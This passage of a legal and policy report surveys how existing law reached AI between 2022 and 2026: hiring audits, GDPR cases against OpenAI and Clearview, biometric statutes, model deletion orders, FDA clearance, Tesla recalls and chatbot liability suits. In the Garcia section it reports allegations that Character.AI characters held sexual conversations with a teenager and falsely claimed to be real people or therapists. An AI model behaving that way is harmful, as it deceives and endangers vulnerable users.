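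In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints.

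These 32 companies had already published audits, so they were probably among the most conscientious in the city. The law made figures public that Title VII had never produced. But it largely let employers choose whether to publish, and it was less effective than the old statutes at changing what any particular company did. Colorado's AI Act, as signed in 2024, went further by requiring employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

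### The federal retreat since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact. It directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September the EEOC told its staff to close the disparate impact charges they were still investigating. In November the CFPB proposed a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not cover disparate impact. By then the EEOC had removed its documents on AI and the CFPB had withdrawn its circular on complex algorithms.

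The order could not repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in 2005 and under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims, so an agency's change of position matters most in lending. Lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit, because the act itself requires it.

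Mobley's case also survived the change. In 2024 the EEOC had filed a brief supporting him that cited guidance it later deleted. In March 2026 Lin still found the agency's long-standing reading of the age law persuasive. States can act too. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student loan company, for $2.5 million over allegations that it had failed to test its AI lending model for disparate impact and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them. Earnest denied the allegations.

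Job applicants have lost more than borrowers in Massachusetts have. An applicant can still sue after the EEOC closes her charge, but the agency will not first use its powers to obtain the employer's hiring figures. She must make a plausible case without them before she can ask a court to order their release.

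## Privacy law: strong in Europe, uneven in the United States

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to almost every organisation that handles information about identifiable people, including companies that train AI on such information. It entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, so a rejected job applicant can see what a hiring program recorded about her without suing. She would receive only her own record, not the program's pass rates for men and women. The United States has no equivalent federal statute.

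### Training on personal data under the GDPR

Information about a living person remains personal data after someone publishes it. Suppose a local newspaper reports a baker's quarrel with a neighbour, and a developer copies the article to train a language model. The developer is now handling the baker's personal data and has several duties towards her:

- It needs a lawful basis, which it must choose from a list of six before it starts. The baker has not consented and has no contract with the developer, so in practice it has to rely on "legitimate interests". It must have a lawful purpose and need the data to achieve it, and the baker's own interests must not outweigh that purpose.
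- It must tell her what it is doing and why. If contacting everyone in the training data would take disproportionate effort, it may publish the information instead.
- It must correct false data about her and consider any objection she makes to its use of her data. In some circumstances she can have the data deleted.

The duty to correct false data is hard to apply to language models. If a model falsely says that a baker went bankrupt, the developer cannot fix the claim by changing a single entry, as a clerk could in a database. The developer can block answers that mention the baker or retrain the model without the article that contained the claim, but retraining is expensive. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and OpenAI said it could not correct the error.

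The GDPR also applies to companies with no European office if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Each EU country has its own data protection authority, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company has a base in the EU, the authority in that country normally leads cross-border cases, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop.

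### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about the bug in the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

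The Garante objected to more than the bug. OpenAI had not told people that it trained on their data, and the Garante saw no lawful basis for the training. ChatGPT also made false statements about people, and nothing stopped young children from using it. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. An article in the newspaper Il Foglio (2023) observed that the Garante had reminded the public that European data protection law already regulated AI.

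OpenAI's executives met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority offered to suspend the restriction, subject to nine conditions.

| Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Explain the training to everyone affected, including people who did not use ChatGPT | Published a privacy policy on training |
| Let people object to training on data obtained from third parties | Offered a form to users across Europe |
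| Correct false personal data, or delete it if correction was impossible | Accepted requests, but was still researching correction |
| Show users the privacy notice before they registered or returned | Added links and a pop-up window |
| Stop citing users' contracts as the basis for training on their data | Switched to legitimate interests |
| Let users refuse training on their own conversations | Offered a form |
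| Ask users their age | Asked for a date of birth or a confirmation of age |
| Verify ages properly from 30 September 2023 | Chose an outside firm, Yoti, to check documents or estimate age from a selfie |
| Run a publicity campaign whose content the Garante had agreed | Gave a newspaper interview and bought newspaper space without prior agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. For a month the Garante had in effect required OpenAI to get approval before offering the product in Italy, though only because OpenAI had already released it there. Some of the changes were less useful than others. A child could pass the first age check by typing a false date of birth, and nobody had solved the problem of correcting inaccurate personal data.

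In a final decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) attributes €9 million of the fine to failures on lawful basis, notice and age checks, and €5.68 million to OpenAI's failure to run the agreed campaign in 2023. The remaining €320,000 was for not notifying the Garante of the bug, which potentially affected 440 Italian users.

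The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training ChatGPT before it began. The first draft of the company's data protection assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release. The decision therefore did not establish that training on public web pages was unlawful, although news reports generally said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. Three days before the Garante announced its decision, the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, had accepted that legitimate interests could justify training in some cases.

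OpenAI argued that it was a research organisation, had not planned to run a major consumer service, and had moved quickly to comply once ChatGPT became popular. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it handles people's data, however few customers it expects. This seems right, since a developer gathers the training data before it has any customers. OpenAI also complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period, according to ThePrint. But the GDPR measures fines against worldwide turnover, and the fine was 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of about €948 million.

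OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the city's court, the Tribunale di Roma, suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided the case. The Garante had sent Ireland the complaint about false statements, which it considered a continuing breach, and had kept the breaches it thought were over by then. Judge Damiana Colla held that this distinction had no basis in law and that any case still awaiting a final decision had to move to the lead authority, in this case Ireland's. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, or whether the GDPR had applied to ChatGPT from the day of release, as the Garante claimed.

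Lawyers disagree about what happens to the case now. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, doubts that it can, because OpenAI had no Irish base when the conduct took place. If it cannot, a company could escape every national authority by opening a European office before any of them reached a decision. That outcome is not inevitable, because Judge Colla clearly expected Ireland to inherit the case and other countries had already sent their files there. But she did not explain how Ireland acquired power over the earlier conduct, and the EU's Court of Justice will probably have to answer that question.

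According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante issued the only final decision in Europe about the launch of ChatGPT, although authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany had also opened inquiries. The same article credits the 2023 restriction with product changes that OpenAI would not have made voluntarily. The emergency order thus achieved considerably more than the fine.

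### Clearview AI in Europe

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media and turns each face into a set of measurements. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture and gets back matching images with links to their sources. By October 2025 the company said it had collected more than 60 billion images, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

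The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify people as especially sensitive, so legitimate interests alone do not justify collecting it. Five European regulators fined the company.

| Country | Date | Fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Overturned in 2023; that ruling reversed in 2025; under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
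| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid |

Clearview contested only the British fine and had paid none of its European fines, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. It had no European office or assets to seize, and American courts do not ordinarily enforce foreign governments' fines. Regulators had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden's authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 for using the software, and the Dutch authority threatened "hefty fines" for companies that work with Clearview, Fortune (2024) reported. These measures can close the European market to Clearview, but they do not remove Europeans' faces from a database that American police search.

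Even in Britain, which has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, the courts have spent years on whether the regulator had the power to act. The first tribunal accepted that Clearview's scraping was related to the monitoring of people in Britain, but it overturned the fine in October 2023 because Clearview served foreign police and government bodies, whose work it held to be outside the regulation. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that serving foreign governments did not exempt a private company (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025) and sent the case back for a decision on the merits. Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an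 order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026).

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law punishes some data protection offences with prison, and that prospect might worry an executive who travels to Europe more than an unpaid fine does. Prosecutors had received the complaint but had not yet charged anyone.

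### Clearview in Illinois

Clearview's American opponents relied on a narrower law, but they could sue the company in a court whose orders it had to obey. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued it in Illinois in 2020 under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. In the settlement of May 2022, Clearview agreed never to give most private companies in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and to let Illinois residents block their faces from search results, an option it had to spend $50,000 advertising.

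The settlement left Clearview free to serve police forces in the rest of the country, which was its main business. Its lawyers said the deal required no material change to how the company operated. That was largely true in 2022, because Clearview had already stopped selling to private companies, but the settlement bars it from resuming those sales.

A separate class action claimed money for people whose photographs Clearview had used. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2025 a judge approved a deal that gave the claimants a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth roughly $52 million on an earlier valuation. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the deal. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a representative of the nationwide class should have agreed to the deal first, because it offered that class comparatively "meager" benefits.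 People outside the states with biometric laws had weaker claims and would have received less.

### Biometric laws in Illinois and Texas

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must give written notice and get written consent before it collects a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, and it may not sell them. Anyone whose rights it violates can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that a claimant need not show any injury beyond the violation. These damages create the same incentive that Arnold and Musser saw in the law on automated calls.

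Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case in 2021, over a feature that recognised people in users' photographs. In 2023 the Illinois court held that each scan was a separate violation, which could multiply the fixed sums. The hamburger chain White Castle, which had scanned its employees' fingers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024 state legislators limited each claimant to one payment.

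Texas has had a similar law since 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can sue under it. None did until February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta over the same Facebook feature. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years, without admitting wrongdoing. The sum was about 90 times the Italian fine against OpenAI. Facebook had already switched the feature off in November 2021 and promised to delete more than a billion people's face data. The Illinois lawsuits probably did more to end the feature than the Texas law, which nobody had enforced while the feature was running.

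### The missing federal statute

American federal privacy law consists of separate statutes for particular kinds of data, such as medical records held by hospitals and insurers, or information collected online from children under 13. None of them covers a photograph on a public website.

Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited companies to the data they needed, banned discriminatory uses of it and required large companies to assess the risks of their algorithms. A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 in July, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Speaker Nancy Pelosi was concerned that it would override stronger protections in California. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. A successor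 bill stalled in June 2024.

The 2022 bill would still not have given Americans the protection Europeans had, because it excluded publicly available information. Nineteen states had passed general privacy laws by the end of 2024, eight of which were in force by then, and those laws have the same exclusion. None of these laws would normally have applied to a developer that copied the article about the baker's quarrel. The United States therefore had a gap in its coverage of training data, although the FTC could still act against a developer that collected data by deceiving its own customers.

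### Model deletion orders

The photo storage company Everalbum told customers that it would apply face recognition to their pictures only if they switched the feature on. It asked for consent in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU, which all had laws on biometric data. But everywhere else it switched the feature on automatically, and until April 2019 customers there could not switch it off. It also promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts, but kept them.

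In January 2021 the FTC proposed an order that required Everalbum to delete those pictures, the face measurements it had taken without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with its customers' pictures. The last requirement distinguishes a model deletion order from an ordinary order to erase data. Suppose a company trains a model on ten million photographs, one million of which it had no right to use. If it deleted only those, it would keep a model that had already learned from them. A model deletion order covers any model built wholly or partly from the unlawful data, so the company would have to train a new one on the remaining nine million. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and had to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so.

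The FTC first imposed this remedy in 2019 on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles. The agency used it again in March 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app had collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty, deleted the data and destroyed the algorithms built from it. Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement in 2023.

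The FTC was more lenient with Amazon. In May 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it had kept children's recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, indefinitely and had not fully honoured parents' requests to delete them. Amazon denied breaking the law. It had to delete certain recordings and location data and stop using them to improve its products, but it did not have to destroy the models it had already trained. Three commissioners warned in a statement that wanting to train better algorithms did not excuse a company from the law on keeping children's data.

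Deletion orders remove the profit from unlawful data, which a fine may not do if the model is worth more than the penalty. They cannot recall copies that customers already hold or compensate anybody, and they do less if the company has already replaced the model. Everalbum had closed its app in August 2020 and said that a month later it had released a new model, trained without its customers' pictures. The orders also rest on thin legal authority. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not defend itself, and the others settled, so no court had ruled on whether the FTC could impose the remedy on a company that contested it. The difficulty would be greatest with a general-purpose model, where a small amount of unlawful data might require the deletion of a system that cost $100 million to train.

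### What changed companies' conduct

European regulators also did more by stopping companies from using data than by fining them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU privacy regulator for many of the largest technology companies, had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026, mostly for matters unrelated to AI. Companies had paid barely €20 million of that, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), because a court must confirm each fine before it falls due. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the regulator went to court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' posts, and X gave up the disputed data within weeks. Both companies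 had European operations to protect, and the regulator acted before or during the training.

Suppose Clearview had copied a holiday photograph of three friends who live in Milan, Chicago and Columbus, Ohio. The friend in Milan had the strongest rights on paper. The Garante had ordered Clearview to delete Italians' data and pay €20 million, but the company had little to protect in Europe and did not pay. Illinois law was weaker and much narrower, but the friend in Chicago could use it to block the photograph from searches. Ohio had no biometric law or general privacy statute, so the friend in Columbus could only hope that a judge would apply an older legal doctrine to facial images.

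## Product safety and liability law: devices, cars and chatbots

Clearview and OpenAI launched their products in the United States without seeking approval. A company selling software to detect tumours in scans usually needed approval first, because American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The claim that AI needed no approval before release was therefore false for medical software long before ChatGPT appeared. The FDA authorised the first AI device on its list in 1995.

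### How the FDA clears AI devices

Medical device makers have three routes to the market. The usual one is called 510(k), after a section of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA clears a device if the maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. If no similar device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials.

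The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,016 entries in December 2024, and 394 of them dated from January 2023 or later. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* analysed a later edition with 1,247 entries and found that 96 per cent had come through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA does not claim that the list is complete, so the true number of AI devices may be higher.

Before clearing a program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, the FDA considers whether it has the same purpose as its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, and whether any difference in technology raises new questions about safety. The maker typically runs the program on stored X-rays that experts have already read, then reports how many tumours it found and how many false alarms it raised. The FDA also reviews whether the study included a suitable range of patients, according to its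 statement in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Raji and colleagues complained that most AI policy assumed the systems worked, but they made an exception for the FDA's guidance on medical software.

Clearance does not ordinarily test whether patients do better. A program can find more tumours than its predicate without helping patients if the extra tumours would never have harmed anyone and finding them leads to needless biopsies. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites an audit of 691 devices that found gaps in the records on study design, randomised trials and patient outcomes.

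Similarity is also a modest standard. The FDA may have cleared the predicate because it resembled an older device, so a long chain of comparisons can lead to a product that no trial has tested. Accuracy can fall along the chain. If the first program finds 90 of 100 tumours, the FDA could accept a second that finds 88, because a small study cannot detect the difference, and then a third that finds 86.

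General-purpose chatbots were not on the list. When the FDA added 171 devices in October 2023, it said that it had not authorised any device that used a large language model. Yet someone with a suspicious mole could photograph it and ask ChatGPT about it. OpenAI did not need the FDA's permission to offer this because it had not marketed ChatGPT for diagnosis, whereas the maker of an app sold to detect skin cancer would have needed it.

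### Tesla's two recalls

Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, none of which covered software that steers and brakes. But a carmaker must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if they meet every standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate, request a recall and, if the maker refuses, order one. Since June 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, so it can get evidence of these crashes without waiting for a complaint, as the EEOC usually must.

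In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with Full Self-Driving Beta, which drives on city streets while a human supervises (Tesla, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, 2023). The cars could go straight from a turn-only lane or roll through a stop sign, and they did not always obey speed limits (Krisher, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*, 2023). Tesla fixed them with an over-the-air software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

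The second recall, in December 2023, covered 2,031,220 cars, some built as early as 2012. It concerned Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot system that keeps a car in its lane while the driver watches the road with hands on the wheel. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) acknowledges that the controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The update made the warnings more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks for when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways or approached traffic lights, and it locked out drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and said it was acting to resolve the investigation, which had begun 28 months earlier with eleven incidents involving parked emergency vehicles.

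NHTSA published its findings in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the evidence was insufficient, the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use, according to Teslarati. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In the others, the car left the road, either on a slippery surface or after the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* counts at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

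That month the agency also began to investigate whether the December update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 further crashes and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes alone do not show that the update failed, because the agency did not report how far the updated cars had driven. By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or nearly 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not show that drivers paid more attention.

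Questions about the safety of Full Self-Driving continued after the February 2023 recall. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and driven against traffic, faults similar to those Tesla had supposedly fixed. A separate investigation concerns crashes in glare, fog and other poor visibility. NHTSA's *PE24031 Close Resume* lists nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026 the agency expanded that investigation to about 3.2 million cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Ends Probe into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In November 2026 CBT News reported that NHTSA was also examining Waymo's robotaxis, because most of their known violations around school buses had happened after a software remedy.

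### Cruise's permits

California did require approval for driverless cars. A company needed one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test them on public roads and another to deploy them. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

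The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, in particular by first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. Within days Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

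California acted in 22 days, while NHTSA took 28 months to get the Autopilot recall. The state moved faster because it only had to withdraw its permission, whereas NHTSA had to establish a defect. Altman had proposed much the same power over AI models, in the form of a licence that an agency could revoke. But the permits had not prevented the accident, and Texas, where Cruise also ran cars, did not require one.

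### What an injured person has to prove

Recalls and permits do not compensate people. A person whom a product has injured usually sues for product liability. Suppose a chatbot advises a user to clean a drain by mixing two household products, and the fumes damage her lungs. She would have to show four things:

1. The chatbot is a product.
2. It was defective. Defects can lie in how the maker built the item, in a design that a reasonable alternative would have made safer, or in a missing warning.
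3. The defect caused the injury. If she would have mixed the products anyway, she loses.
4. She suffered the right kind of damage, normally physical injury or harm to other property. A customer who lost only money, as Moffatt did to Air Canada's chatbot, would need a different claim.

This is the strict liability that Dickinson considered for self-driving cars. In practice it often differs little from negligence, since American courts mostly judge designs and warnings by whether they were reasonable. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposes strict liability for AI. In a passage quoted by JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he argues that courts see the injury in front of them but cannot weigh benefits spread across many other users.

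The user could also sue for negligence, whether or not the chatbot is a product. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and injured her as a result. Evidence that engineers knew about the bad advice and did not fix it would help a great deal, but she would have to get it from the company.

Claims of defective design and inadequate warnings work fairly well for software inside a car, because a car is clearly a product. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a woman after its driver reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver but held Tesla responsible on both claims.

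### Why chatbots were a doubtful fit

Courts generally do not regard words and ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass and which other courts had held to be products. It suggested that software that failed to work as designed might also be a product. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms resembles both the book and the charts. It also resembles a service, because the user doesn't own it and either pays monthly or uses it free.

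Another difficulty is deciding whose design was defective. One company may train the model, a second may build an app on it, and a user may write the personality of the character that gives the harmful answer. A claimant has to trace the harm to a choice that one of them made.

It was also unclear whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for their users' posts, protected chatbot companies. The statute does not protect anyone who helped to create the content, even in part, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the section would not cover poetry or polemics written by AI. Companies have a better argument for protection when a chatbot only quotes or summarises a web page, as a search engine does. In *Robot Regulations*, Perritt linked the question to an already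 "unresolved debate" about Section 230 and recommended waiting to see how the technology developed. No appeals court had decided the question by the end of 2024.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, who lived in Florida, sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had started using it in April 2023, when he was 14. She alleged that he became dependent on it, that characters held sexual conversations with him, and that some claimed to be real people or licensed therapists. He took his own life in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Garcia also sued the company's two founders, who had worked on chatbots at Google, and Google itself, which had supplied computing power and later licensed the company's technology.

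In January 2025, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected their users' right to receive what the characters wrote. Their motion relied on decades of rulings against people who blamed films, games or music for a death. AEI, a free-market think tank, published a sympathetic account of the motion.

On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks whether it would add up to a plausible legal claim. There are no witnesses, and the judge does not weigh evidence. When Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue in May 2025, she therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death. US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) records what she did decide:

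- The app counted as a product to the extent that Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not about the ideas its characters expressed. Conway drew on a Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by a person hit by one of its drivers, because the complaint was that the app had distracted the driver.
- Character Technologies owed users a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.
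- Garcia could sue over the lack of a warning, since she alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger.
- Google might be liable as the supplier of a component and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies.
- The company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and the conduct was not aimed at Garcia. The order does not discuss Section 230.

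The law professor Eric Goldman criticised nearly all of this in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought it obvious that words strung together are speech, whoever the speaker is. He also called the line between an app's design and its ideas illusory, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app communicates. This objection is strong against Garcia's complaint that the characters stuttered and hesitated like people, since those mannerisms consist of words. It is weaker against her complaints about missing age checks and reporting tools, which the company could have added without changing anything the characters wrote.

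Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring them. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required them on pornography websites, so the prohibition is not as absolute as he supposed. His worry about Google is harder to answer, because developers may stop letting others build on their models if supplying them can create liability for whatever another business builds. But Conway's reasoning was narrower, since it relied on allegations that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies and had known of the danger from its own research.

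Defendants in federal court cannot automatically appeal a refusal to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out, so the two sides moved on to gathering evidence. In January 2026 they agreed to settle. The court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as "in principle". No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's view that the app could be a product. Her ruling does not bind other judges, but lawyers for other families can cite it.

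The lawsuits probably still changed the product. After the first lawsuit, Character.AI announced parental controls and other safety features for teenagers, and it later barred under-18s from open-ended chat. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive partly blamed legal and regulatory difficulties, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

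### The European directive

The EU has legislated on whether software is a product, a question Conway decided for only one case. Its 1985 Product Liability Directive defined products as movable goods and electricity, so European claimants faced much the same doubt about software as American ones. The revised directive, adopted in October 2024, lists software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not help anyone injured between 2022 and 2024.

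The directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, liable without proof of carelessness. It counts medically recognised harm to psychological health as damage. It also addresses the evidence problem that Arnold and Musser had raised. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A company can rebut these presumptions.

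The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled against a reader who injured her skin by following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on it for hours. The court held that the advice was not part of the newspaper as a physical product. A European court will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a defect in software or merely information. The directive also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a business.

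### Regulated products and chatbots

The table sets out how American safety and liability law applied to each kind of product between late 2022 and the end of 2024.

| | AI medical devices | Cars with driving software | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by existing law | Yes | Yes | Negligence, probably; product liability, uncertain |
| Dedicated law | Mostly FDA guidance | Federal crash reports; permits in some states | A few state disclosure rules |
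| Enforcement | Review of each new type of device | Recalls; suspension of Cruise's permits | Garcia's suit, with no ruling until 2025 |
| Approval before release | Yes, mostly by similarity | Only for driverless cars in some states | None |

The columns differ because of history more than physical form, since a program that reads X-rays is no more a physical object than ChatGPT is. Congress gave regulators power over unsafe cars in 1966 and over medical devices in 1976, and that power extended to AI when companies put it into cars and devices. Congress had never given regulators similar power over products that answer questions. The claim that AI was unregulated was therefore false for devices and cars on coverage and enforcement, and also false for devices on approval. For chatbots, the claim was true on approval, while coverage was unresolved. Companies can still lose money when the law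 is unresolved, and Character Technologies and Google settled Garcia's lawsuit before a jury could decide it.

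## What the law required of general-purpose model developers

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without asking any American agency for permission or notifying one in advance. No federal or state law required it to test the model, publish the results or hire an outside auditor. It did have the duties of any business, such as not lying about the product and not knowingly collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. But no agency was responsible for assessing how dangerous the model was.

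In July 2023 CNAS (2023), a Washington security policy think tank, wrote that the development and deployment of the most advanced models was "currently largely unregulated". It then asked for guardrails "on top of existing sector-specific regulation", so its claim was about the models, not about how banks or hospitals used them. That narrower claim was accurate. OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4 and published an account of the risks it found, calling its own safeguards "limited" and brittle, but no law required it to improve them before releasing the model.

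### Promises and reports

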